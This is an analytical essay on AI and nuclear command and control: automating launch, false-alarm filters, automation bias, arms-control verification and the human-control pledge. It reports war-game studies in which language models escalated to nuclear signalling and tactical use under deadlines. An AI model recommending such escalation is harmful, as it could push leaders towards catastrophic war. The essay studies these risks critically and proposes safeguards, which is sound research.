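chance of decapitation × loss from failed retaliation > chance of a false trigger × cost of a false trigger + loss of control

"Decapitation" here means an attack that leaves nobody able to order retaliation. The chances are for a ten-year period, and the losses are in arbitrary units, with a nuclear war set at 100. The two columns differ only in the chance of decapitation.

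| | Survivable force | Vulnerable force |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of decapitation | 0.1% | 3% |
| Loss from failed retaliation | 100 | 100 |
| **Expected loss if he does not automate** | **0.1** | **3** |
| Chance of a false trigger | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Cost of a false trigger | 100 | 100 |
| Loss of control | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Expected loss if he automates** | **1** | **1** |
| Better choice for the ruler | Keep the decision | Automate |

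With these numbers, the ruler should automate once the chance of decapitation passes 1 per cent. The result for the vulnerable force is easily reversed, though. If the chance of a false trigger were also 3 per cent, the expected loss from automating would be 3.5 and he should keep the decision. He should also keep it if he valued his personal control at 3 instead of 0.5. The chance of a false trigger matters because a small or poor nuclear state, which may have the most reason to automate, is also likely to have fewer sensors with which to check a warning.

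The loss from failed retaliation is the hardest term to interpret, because firing back would not save anyone the first attack had killed. Most of the 100 is the harm from the attack itself, which an enemy might not have risked if it had expected retaliation. So the machine is worth much less to the ruler if his enemies don't know about it or don't believe in it.

The formula also counts only the ruler's own losses, although a false trigger would devastate another country as well, which is why rivals might want an agreement. A ruler whose nuclear force could survive a first strike will keep the launch decision in his own interest, even without an agreement, but he also needs rival rulers to keep theirs. He gives up almost nothing by pledging this, but a pledge would be most useful from the rulers who have the strongest reasons to refuse.

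Other countries can also make automation less attractive by making decapitation less likely. According to Lowther and McGiffin's first article, the United States learned of Perimeter and then used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not directly target the Soviet leadership. In the example, the ruler would keep the decision if such reassurance cut the chance of decapitation from 3 to 0.9 per cent.

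### Using automation to frighten an opponent

An automatic system might also make nuclear threats more believable, a benefit the calculation leaves out. Threatening a country that can retaliate is not very convincing, because carrying out the threat would be suicidal. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away his steering wheel has an advantage, because his opponent knows he can no longer swerve. Handing the launch decision to a computer could work in the same way, because the computer would launch as programmed even if launching was irrational.

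Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in two surveys of the British public and one of British members of parliament (MPs). Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the first version, Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces, without explicitly threatening nuclear use. In the other versions, he promised to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if NATO used them, and either he kept the launch decision or an AI system would launch automatically once Russian sensors detected NATO's action. After each version they read, respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied Putin's warning, and said whether they would support defying it.

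The public respondents read the first version and then one of the two explicit threats, while the MPs read all three versions. The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat that Putin controlled.

| Respondents | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for crossing the line | Perceived risk of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 citizens, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower; 20% strongly opposed, against 10.9% | Over 13 points higher |
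| About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

The MPs' answers are the most relevant, since MPs are closer to real decisions, but also the most puzzling. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent whether Putin or a computer had control, yet they were less willing to cross a line enforced by a computer. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for the computer, which nobody can bargain with, and so avoided risking the worst outcome. Or the MPs may have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down. The experiment did not test either explanation.

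Automation also had a small effect on MPs, shifting their average answer on crossing the line by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. Replacing the vague threat with an explicit one that left the decision to Putin had shifted it by 0.39 points, so a ruler could get most of the effect by threatening openly and keeping the decision.

The second public survey left out a sentence saying that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision, because a real system might allow an override. With the milder wording, the difference in support for crossing the line was no longer significant. This might mean that the threat works best when people think nobody can stop the machine. But the milder wording still affected the MPs.

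In all the surveys, respondents learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real ruler would have to convince his opponents himself, and he could not realistically show them the source code. In their 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz point out that he might also claim to have automated the decision while keeping it, and that opponents would know he could be bluffing. They think claims of automation might be more believable from autocratic regimes known to distrust their military.

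The surveys measured how a threatened country might react, not whether any ruler would build such a system. To get the full benefit, a ruler would have to give up the power to stop a launch, or convince others that he had, and most rulers want to keep that power. A ruler losing a conventional war might accept that condition. For a secure ruler, a gain of nine percentage points among foreign legislators is too small to justify the risk of an accidental nuclear war.

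### Regime type, vulnerability or the leader

A state's vulnerability seems to predict its attitude to human control better than its regime type or leader does. The clearest examples of states that provided for automatic or nearly automatic retaliation are the Soviet Union and North Korea, whose leaders feared a decapitation strike. The United States, Britain and France, which keep missile submarines at sea that could survive a first strike, have made some of the broadest pledges to maintain human control.

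China fits the pattern less well, because its leaders chose strict control even when their force was small and vulnerable. Its arsenal is now growing from roughly 600 warheads towards about 1,500 by 2035, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. That growth may have made the Lima principle easier for China to accept. Russia also fits poorly, because it has kept Perimeter despite having a large arsenal and submarines. The vulnerability of the leaders may therefore matter more than the vulnerability of the weapons.

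Regime type predicts much less. China is an autocracy and affirmed the same sentence on human control as the United States, while two people working in military education in a democracy proposed an automatic system for the United States. Fear of coups isn't decisive either, because it gives an autocrat reasons both to keep the launch decision and to automate its execution.

There seems to be no systematic research on whether some kinds of leader are more willing than others to automate a launch. The American pledge survived the change from Biden to Trump, two very different presidents, which suggests that personality matters less than the position they shared. China's leader, regime and forces were practically the same when it refused in Seoul and when it agreed in Lima, so none of these three factors can explain the change.

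This argument rests on nine nuclear-armed states, and its two clearest cases, Perimeter and North Korea's "automatic" strike, are uncertain. If either turned out to need a human decision, there would be much less evidence that vulnerability best predicts whether a state will automate launch.

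## Whether the decision stays human when AI shapes the information

A government could keep every human-control pledge and still let software determine what its leader believes when he decides. If a president orders a strike because a faulty model led him to believe that hundreds of missiles were on their way, a human has still made the decision. Perry World House observes that public discussion tends to begin with an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons on its own, which governments have found fairly easy to disavow. Daryl Kimball argues in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that keeping a human in the loop is necessary but not enough, because AI may distort the information leaders use and the choices they consider.

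Leaders have long depended on radars, computers and staff officers for warning of an attack, so Kimball's objection matters most if AI makes mistakes more frequent or harder to catch.

### What the three militaries have disclosed

American officials have said the most on this question. According to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, has called AI integral to the command's mission and said that it will not replace humans in key decisions. He also said that it can flag signs of change long before an analyst spots them and quickly model missions for leaders. He conceded that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in adopting new technology. The Arms Control Association notes that in October 2024 his predecessor saw potential for "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities".

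These statements show that the command already uses AI to analyse data and wants it to help with planning. They don't show whether AI sorts missile-warning data or drafts the options that would reach the president. It is reasonable to infer that AI will do at least some of this, since Chris McGuire, the former White House official, told ChinaTalk that AI "has to be throughout our NC3 complex".

China and Russia seem to have made no comparable official statements. China's 2025 white paper and Russia's report to the 2026 NPT conference affirm human control but don't describe what AI does in their nuclear forces. Kimball writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to add AI to nuclear command and control, but he names no Chinese or Russian system. Intelligence about an enemy's conventional forces would also matter in a nuclear crisis, so AI probably already affects some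 of what Xi and Putin would hear. It is not publicly known whether their missile-warning systems use AI.

### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was monitoring the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites from a bunker south of Moscow. His computer reported an American missile launch with high confidence, and then four more. Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and he reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warning.

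Petrov later explained his reasons to David Hoffman, who retells the story in *The Dead Hand*. He expected the United States to start a nuclear war with hundreds of missiles, not five, and he distrusted the new system. Ground radars showed no missiles, although they could not have seen a real one until several minutes after launch.

Most of this account depends on Petrov's memory. He had no power to launch a nuclear strike himself, and Russia's mission to the UN said in 2006 that neither country would have considered one on the evidence of a single warning system. But Petrov's report influenced what his superiors believed, less than a month after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner.

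If engineers had trained a modern image-recognition model on enough pictures of sunlit clouds, it might have rejected the reflections before an alarm sounded and spared Petrov the choice. But the alignment of sun, cloud and satellite that night was unusual, and models often do badly with events missing from their training data.

The same model could have made the night more dangerous. Petrov's best argument rested on how he thought Americans would fight, which no satellite image shows. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI described military targeting as a process that passes data from a sensor "through a series of humans", and predicted that AI would automate some of the intermediate stages. Petrov was an intermediate stage in the Soviet warning process. If software had combined the data and sent its conclusion straight to the General Staff, nobody in the bunker would have had a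 chance to object.

A filter could also make the opposite error. Engineers who had studied the 1983 alarm might train it to treat very small attacks as glitches. It might then screen out a warning of five real missiles heading for the leadership in Moscow, which is roughly what a decapitation strike could look like.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on assumptions inside the software. Suppose that the chance of an American attack on a tense night is 1 in 100,000, that the satellites would detect a real attack 99 per cent of the time, and that they report a false one on one night in 1,000. The chance that a warning is real is then:

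(0.00001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 1 per cent

Suppose also that only one real attack in 100 would begin with as few as five missiles, while half of all false alarms would show that few. Taking the number of missiles into account, as Petrov did, divides the odds of an attack by 50 and lowers the chance of one to about 0.02 per cent.

A model also needs a starting assumption about how likely an attack is. With no real nuclear attacks to train it on, its engineers might use simulations, half of which contain an attack. If the model then assumed the same 50 per cent chance in real use, it would rate the same satellite warning as 99.9 per cent certain. Competent engineers would try to correct this, but they don't know the true chance of an attack either. An officer who sees only "99.9 per cent" cannot tell which assumption produced it.

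An enemy might also deceive the model. In Breaking Defense's *No such thing as a regional conflict anymore, Stratcom chief says* (2026), Correll warns that adversaries could use advanced AI to improve their cyber operations and "generate convincing disinformation at scale". He says states are experimenting with deepfakes and influence campaigns aimed at government decisions as well as public opinion.

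Faking a missile on infrared satellites and radar at once would be hard. It might be easier to corrupt the intelligence used to interpret a doubtful signal. For example, a forged recording of a Russian general ordering an attack could make a five-missile strike seem plausible. Software that merged the satellite data, the radar data and the recording into one score could also hide that they conflicted.

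### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence for following it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for both with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. The countries were the P5, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Sweden. The samples represented the adult population, except in China and Russia, where they covered only urban adults.

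Horowitz and Kahn examined what made people rely on advice when identifying aircraft, a task that fairly junior military personnel perform. Some respondents received advice from a human and others from an AI system, which the researchers described as either highly competent or less so.

How much people relied on AI depended on their knowledge and experience of it. People with the least experience were slightly averse to AI, those with a little experience relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most experienced. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and how competent the adviser was said to be.

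The study applies more to the officers who grade a warning than to the president who receives it, because Horowitz and Kahn deliberately chose a task that White House officials would not perform. A president who has used chatbots but knows little about how they fail might belong to the overconfident group, though this is a guess. Horowitz and Kahn also cite earlier research showing that people grow warier of algorithms as the stakes rise, so he might instead become more sceptical. Scepticism would be dangerous too if it led him to ignore a model that had correctly identified a false alarm.

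Military training may help people avoid relying too much on AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that people at West Point, the American army's academy, had better calibrated views of AI than the general public and were less prone to automation bias. This is encouraging for warning officers, but presidents and party leaders don't receive that training. The paper also describes another risk, that senior commanders can make poor decisions about how their organisation uses an AI system.

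In 2003, the American army's Patriot air-defence system was involved in two accidents that killed three people. Its automated tracking and identification failed to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy missiles or aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn blame a combination of machine error, human error and an established habit of leaving the system on its automated settings. People were in the loop, but the army had accustomed them to letting the system proceed.

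### Less time and fewer choices

Correll expects adversaries' AI to support targeting "in ways that compress decision timelines". If an enemy can find and strike mobile missiles faster, the state that owns them has less time to decide whether to use them. Faster analysis by that state could offset this, but only if the government gave the president the time saved instead of using it to launch sooner.

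Time pressure also makes other failures worse. Horowitz and Kahn treat it as well established that people rely on automation more when short of time, so they did not test this. Kimball warned in a July speech that AI's speed could endanger human oversight of both war plans and the decisions based on them. Planners can spend months reviewing a strike plan written in peacetime, but not one that software writes during a crisis.

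The same software could narrow the president's choices before he sees them. Kimball fears that commanders will receive "algorithm-generated menus of response options" that leave out creative solutions. A program that ranks options during an attack would probably favour goals it can measure, such as destroying enemy missiles or limiting casualties. The benefits of waiting ten minutes or phoning the other leader are much harder to measure, although either might prevent a war.

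An option that seems sensible to the people who built the software can also mean something else to the enemy. *Waltzing into uncertainty*, an academic article that uses Russia as its case, argues that the effects of AI depend on the strategic assumptions behind its use. Nuclear powers understand deterrence differently, so a model built on American assumptions might recommend a limited strike as a signal of restraint, while Russian leaders might see it as the start of a larger attack. The president would have chosen freely among the options without knowing that they depended on American assumptions about deterrence.

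### How language models have behaved in war games

Researchers have studied what AI might recommend by having large language models, the technology behind chatbots, play war games. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with teams of national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The game had two moves and 21 possible actions, and the models and experts agreed on about half of the actions.

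The differences on the rest depended partly on which model the researchers used and how they used it. The models' aggressiveness varied depending on whether they simulated a discussion between team members or only stated the team's actions. The simulated discussions contained little real interaction, and the models did not reflect how players' backgrounds affected their choices. These models are now old, so their exact level of aggression means little. The more useful result is that a small change in how staff questioned a model could change its advice.

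In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer games at King's College London, with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash playing the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war.

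News reports focused on the figure of 95 per cent. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that nuclear weapons were used in that share of the games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applied the figure to threats in its headline, but quoted Payne as applying it to tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with smaller weapons on military targets.

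In one passage, the paper gives 95 per cent as the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. In another, it gives the same figure for games with tactical nuclear use. In each case that would be 20 of the 21 games, and the paper's results for the individual models are consistent with both counts.

| Model (14 games each, counting both sides when it played itself) | Nuclear signalling or higher | Tactical threshold or higher | Threat to cities or higher | Strategic nuclear war |
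|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each of the 21 games had two players, making 42 performances. The percentages imply that 41 of them included nuclear signalling and 32 reached the tactical threshold. At least one side still crossed that threshold in almost every game.

The count of tactical use may also be slightly too high. It includes every action at or above a certain score on Payne's scale, and two of those actions are only threats of a strategic strike. A game could therefore count as nuclear use because of a threat alone. Three times, a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

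An accident rule pushed the results in the same direction. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more aggressive, and never with a milder one. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, reports that this happened 46 times in the 21 games. Two of the three cases of strategic nuclear war occurred because the rule replaced a less extreme action chosen by GPT-5.2. Gemini chose the third deliberately. Counting individual actions instead of games, the critique also finds that even the most aggressive model chose tactical use or worse at most 11 per cent of the time.

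The rules also rewarded escalation. After each turn, territory shifted towards whichever side had acted more aggressively, and a side that gained enough territory won outright. This may help explain why no model ever chose any of the eight concession options. Payne suggests that training might make models reluctant to give way, or that they might be concerned for their reputation, but the rules also gave them a simpler reason, since conceding could lose them territory.

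Payne's results on deadlines are the most relevant to launch decisions. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also had more alarming scenarios, including one in which the side that hesitated would face "total annihilation", and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario. But launch on warning would combine a deadline with a threat of annihilation, and a model that gave moderate advice in peacetime tests might not do so then.

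Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that games between models teach us about models and very little about people. They also suggest that the models' aggression may come from their training data. Published nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Records of private meetings in which officials express doubts rarely become training data, so models may have learned from what governments say to frighten each other.

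This objection rules out using the games to predict how Trump or Xi would behave. It is weaker against using them to study AI advisers, because then the model's behaviour is the subject of study. But the models in Payne's games played leaders who wanted to win, and might answer differently if a president asked for advice on avoiding a war. The language of the request may matter too. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that all of Payne's games were in English and asks whether other languages could make models more restrained.

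None of these studies tested a national leader with an AI adviser and a few minutes to decide. Horowitz and Kahn gave people advice in a low-stakes task, and Payne tested models in high-stakes scenarios without human participants. Together, the studies make it plausible that a leader under pressure would accept aggressive advice from a machine, but they don't show how likely this is.

### How AI could lower the risk

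People and older computers have made serious mistakes with nuclear warnings too, including the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980. McGuire and Correll both expect AI to improve warning. If AI detected unusual troop movements a week before an attack, a president could use the week to ask questions, move forces out of danger or call the rival leader.

Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, suggested that the case for using AI is strongest in peacetime or early in an alert. He thinks that once missiles are flying and a president has five minutes, the situation is already terrible whoever decides. Payne's results offer some support for using AI early, since GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in the games without deadlines.

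AI could also make advice clearer. A program could show the president that the satellites and radars disagree, how often similar warnings have been false and what would happen if he waited. Panda and Reddie propose using language models in war games to help human players think through an adversary's likely responses. Leaders and their staff could practise with such tools long before a crisis and might learn where the models fail.

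A more far-reaching idea in the LessWrong critique is an AI system, run by a third party, that could veto an escalation but never start one. The veto could stop a leader acting on a false warning. However, a nuclear power would be unlikely to accept it, because an enemy who hacked the system could prevent retaliation. A system that could only raise objections would be easier to accept, but a determined leader could ignore it.

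CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that the balance of AI capabilities between rivals is unlikely to change how much risk of escalation they perceive. It identifies attacks on the networks that carry the data as a greater concern. A country that disabled an enemy's warning software might leave the enemy unable to detect an attack, and the loss of contact might even activate a system like Perimeter. Improving its own software gives a country little protection against this, since a more capable warning network is also a more tempting target.

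A country's vulnerability to a first strike might tempt its ruler to automate a launch, and it would also affect how he tuned a warning filter. A country that is sure it could retaliate can tune its filter to reduce false alarms. If it is unsure, it has reason to accept more of them, so the same technology could make one nuclear power more patient and another more likely to launch by mistake.

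## How the pledge could be made specific and checkable

A government cannot see from outside how a rival has tuned its warning software or whether an officer still checks the result. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements between states must turn the broad principle of human control into "operational safeguards". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, likewise hoped that Trump and Xi would begin turning the Lima principle into concrete measures (*Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, 2026).

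### Why missile counting does not work for software

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Satellites could photograph silos, submarine bases and airfields, and each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. The host country covered the warheads on a missile before inspectors saw them, so inspectors could count them without learning their design.

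Inspectors can count missiles because they are large, take a long time to build and don't change between inspections. Software, however, costs almost nothing to copy, and an engineer can replace it overnight. The same computers could run a maintenance schedule or a launch program. Covering sensitive parts of the system during inspections would not help, because inspectors would need to see those parts.

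It is also unclear what they would count. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, writes that the US Air Force alone owns over 100 separate NC3 systems, and that a "staggering number" of systems outside NC3 feed into it or could do so. Countries also define NC3 differently. According to Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, China uses the term mainly for the software in its command systems, while the United States includes the whole infrastructure for warning, planning and directing forces. A limit of ten AI systems in NC3 would therefore cover different kinds of systems in each country.

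Secrecy also makes the pledge hard to check. An inspector who learned from the code how a warning filter works would also learn how to fool it, and a map of the links between headquarters and missiles would help an enemy plan a decapitation strike. A government could instead hand over a cryptographic fingerprint of a program, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the code. Inspectors could then confirm that the program had not changed, but not what it did or whether the military was using it.

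The best visible evidence of human control is probably a warhead stored away from its missile, because software alone cannot launch a warhead stored this way. Satellites can monitor storage sites and the roads leading out of them. But a country that stores its warheads this way cannot launch on warning, so the United States and Russia would have to change their whole nuclear posture to do it. Without making that change, governments can still exchange doctrines, test methods and accounts of accidents, and observe each other's exercises.

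### Seven measures and their price

The proposals below run roughly from the least to the most ambitious.

| Measure | What a state would do | What it would reveal | What it would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed definitions | List the steps that need a person | An outline of its procedures | Freedom to reinterpret its pledge |
| Fail-safe review | Have experts look for ways its own system could fail | That it held a review, and the scope | Money, and any excuse for ignoring known faults |
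| Published testing standards | Publish the tests that AI must pass before use | Its methods, though not its scores | Some speed in adopting new software |
| Notification of incidents | Tell rivals about malfunctions that could look like an attack | Some of its failures | The option of denying them |
| Separation of networks | Keep AI physically apart from launch systems | The general layout | Speed, and the savings from shared networks |
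| Two-person and physical authentication | Make people operate hardware that software cannot | Its launch procedures, perhaps in a demonstration | Launches without crews |
| Binding text | Accept a legal duty and report on it | Where it uses AI and how it limits the risks | The right to change its policy at will |

### Defining control

A useful definition would have to cover the separate jobs within nuclear command. Shanahan lists the five in American doctrine: managing forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing forces. Governments could specify, for each job, which steps need a person and what that person must be able to see and stop. For monitoring, they might require an officer to see the satellite and radar data separately before software combines them. They could leave out most of force management, which includes maintenance and logistics.

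Some governments have already published enough about their launch procedures to begin with. India has said that only the political council of its Nuclear Command Authority can authorise nuclear use, and that an executive council advises it. Su and colleagues think published procedures like these could make talks more concrete.

Definitions would also expose disagreements. In December 2024 Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", because the military had not fully studied the technology. His wording leaves room for a different answer once AI improves, whereas the American pledge doesn't depend on how good AI is.

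A Chinese scholar quoted in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* wants a shared definition of human control so that the United States and China cannot use the same words for different levels of autonomy. Agreeing on a definition has been difficult in talks about conventional weapons, where the Pentagon prefers the term human "judgment" and Russia rejects "meaningful" control. Su and colleagues therefore suggest discussing nuclear weapons separately.

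### Reviews and tests at home

In a fail-safe review, a government looks for ways its nuclear weapons could be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. The Pentagon commissioned one in the early 1990s under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former UN ambassador. Su and colleagues cite another American review in 2022, and they want any future review to cover failures of AI models and threats to information security. Shanahan would extend the search to conventional sensors, intelligence systems and language models whose output eventually reaches nuclear planners. He would also use red teams, groups that try to break or mislead a system before an enemy does.

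A rival gains from an honest review even if it never sees the findings, because an accidental launch might be aimed at it. The rival can't tell whether the review was honest, but it has little reason to object to one.

The Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) reports that workshop participants knew of no process or metrics for judging proposals to use more AI in United States NC3. Published testing standards could provide them. Perry World House argues that AI's commercial origins help because companies' testing practices are already partly public, so an agreement could refer to them more easily than to a classified programme.

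Commercial tests were not designed for missile warning, though. A nuclear standard might require a model to recognize simulations of the 1979, 1980 and 1983 false alarms as false, and the officers using it to catch errors planted by testers. Governments could publish the method but keep the scores secret, since an enemy could exploit a list of what the model misses. Governments would still have few real cases on which to test the model.

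Shanahan also wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that help planners develop nuclear options. This would take little effort and wouldn't require another country's consent. A president could then at least ask which parts of his briefing a language model had written.

### What the hotline did in 1967

Confidence-building measures assume that a war can start because one side misreads the other. Two governments that want to avoid this can gain from explaining what they are doing, even if they trust each other on little else. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and in 1963 the two governments set up a direct teletype link, the hotline.

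War on the Rocks (2026) notes that the United States used the hotline during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In June 1967 Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and American carriers sent aircraft towards the ship. Soviet commanders could have thought that the United States was joining the war. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate.

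Johnson knew why the aircraft had taken off and had time to explain, and the Soviet navy could watch where they went. The comparison with AI fails on all three points, because a government might not know why its software had probed a rival's warning network, the exchange might be over in seconds, and the rival could not confirm an innocent explanation by watching. The government could also deny responsibility for software more easily than for aircraft from an American carrier.

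But a hotline can help even if nobody explains the software. According to War on the Rocks, a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, during American operations against Iran. If that account is right, a quick question to Beijing might have shown that the report was wrong, even if nobody knew how the AI had produced it.

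The hotline also works only if someone answers it. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, so the incident channel that Washington announced in September 2026 may depend more on whether China answers than on technology. Voluntary measures are also easy to abandon. War on the Rocks gives the example of Russia, which announced in 2023 that it would stop sharing the information on its armed forces called for by the Vienna Document, a European agreement. Even Russia's halt had some use, because a country that suddenly stops reporting gives its neighbours a warning.

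### Keeping AI away from the missiles

In a July speech for the Arms Control Association, Daryl Kimball proposed that AI used for early warning should stay physically disconnected from launch authority. Pravda.Ru, a Russian news site, describes hardware for this, though it doesn't name the experts behind the idea. One device is the data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction. A typical design has a light transmitter at one end of an optical fibre and a receiver at the other, with no path back. The AI's analysis could pass through the diode to a human operator at a command centre, but the AI would have no two-way connection through which to explore or operate the launch system.

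A diode doesn't check whether data are true, so it would let a false warning through. Separation makes it harder for AI, or a hacker who has taken it over, to launch a missile. But it doesn't prevent AI from misleading a president, which Shanahan thinks may be the more serious danger.

Military networks are also moving away from separation. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) reports that American NC3 is changing from analog to digital technology, that several organisations are responsible for buying it, and that there is pressure to align it with wider military networks. RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?* finds that conventional command systems increasingly depend on commercial cloud services and satellites. A government that wanted real separation would have to pay for duplicate equipment and check every later upgrade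 for new connections.

Kimball would also ban AI-assisted software from choosing nuclear targets, including during a war. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that when a president has only minutes to decide, AI could help him compare the military effects and civilian harm of different strikes more carefully than he can today. If so, the ban might leave him less well informed. A narrower rule could let AI estimate harm but leave people to choose the targets, although the estimates would still influence the choice.

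Physical authentication is easier to show to a rival than anything that relies on software. American crews already turn keys, and Pravda.Ru mentions mechanical two-key systems and analog fuses that software could not override. Visiting officers could watch a drill in a launch centre and see that people had to act. But they could not rule out another way to launch the missiles, and Perimeter's command rockets may provide one. Launch officers also check only that an order is authentic, so their keys would not stop a valid order based on a false warning.

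### Making it binding

Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to commit to human control, ideally in a binding agreement, and to build "firebreaks" into their command systems. These are automatic stops that block any step towards nuclear use until a person approves it. Under his proposal, governments would also report regularly to a standing group of experts on how they use AI. In his September article for the Arms Control Association, he also proposes independent audits.

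Su and colleagues suggest a ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, none of which is thought to be in operation yet. The ban might have to cover every autonomous vehicle that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, because otherwise a government could evade it by calling a nuclear drone conventional. Russia would probably object most, because it has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone.

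A legally binding pledge would be more embarrassing to break, but violations would be no easier to detect. Audits would help only if the auditors could see the systems, and no nuclear power is likely to let a rival's experts do that. Shanahan considered formal agreements unlikely in the near term.

Domestic law may be more realistic. In *Modernizing Arms Control*, Guerra (2025) calls a legal requirement for a human in the loop essential but insufficient. In 2023 members of Congress introduced a bill to forbid spending federal money on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system. Such a law would not bind China or Russia, but it would have more force than the policy statement in section 1638 because officials need money to build an autonomous launch system.

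### Whether nuclear AI is an easier subject

Perry World House suggests that there "might be greater potential" for agreements on AI in the nuclear domain than on other uses of AI or other nuclear questions. Concern about AI has already produced modest progress outside traditional arms control, while the United States, Russia and China are far from agreeing on limits to their arsenals. In *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear*, the Center for AI Policy also expects an agreement on nuclear weapons to be far easier than one on other autonomous weapons.

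Human control over the launch decision does seem easier for rival states to agree on, but this may be because, as AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues, Biden and Xi ruled out something they would never have considered. Limits on AI in warning and targeting are harder to agree on, because AI might give a military an advantage there. Commitments on nuclear AI are also harder to check than a limit on missiles, so nuclear AI may be the easier subject only as long as neither side asks for proof of compliance.

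Perry World House also plays down the speed of AI progress, since militaries absorb new technology slowly and an agreement reached now would cover systems that will keep changing for years. Scharre and Depp (2026) lend this some support in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, where they say that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on planning, intelligence and office work. However, intelligence is one of the ways AI influences a nuclear decision. Governments may have years to agree on rules for launch systems, but much less time to agree on rules for the analysis that informs a president.

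### The value of a pledge nobody can check

*Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (Townhall, 2026), a column by a former officer of the Pentagon's command center, argues that arms control "that cannot be verified is theater." It recommends limits on behaviour that rivals can observe instead of inspections of code. But its first red line, "no autonomous authorization of strategic attack", is close to the existing pledges and just as hard to verify before an attack.

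The sceptics have a stronger argument from history. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspection system. Cheating on a human-control pledge would usually bring less benefit, because an automatic launch system deters only enemies who know about it. But the Soviet Union built Perimeter without announcing it, so deterrence is not the only reason to want such a system.

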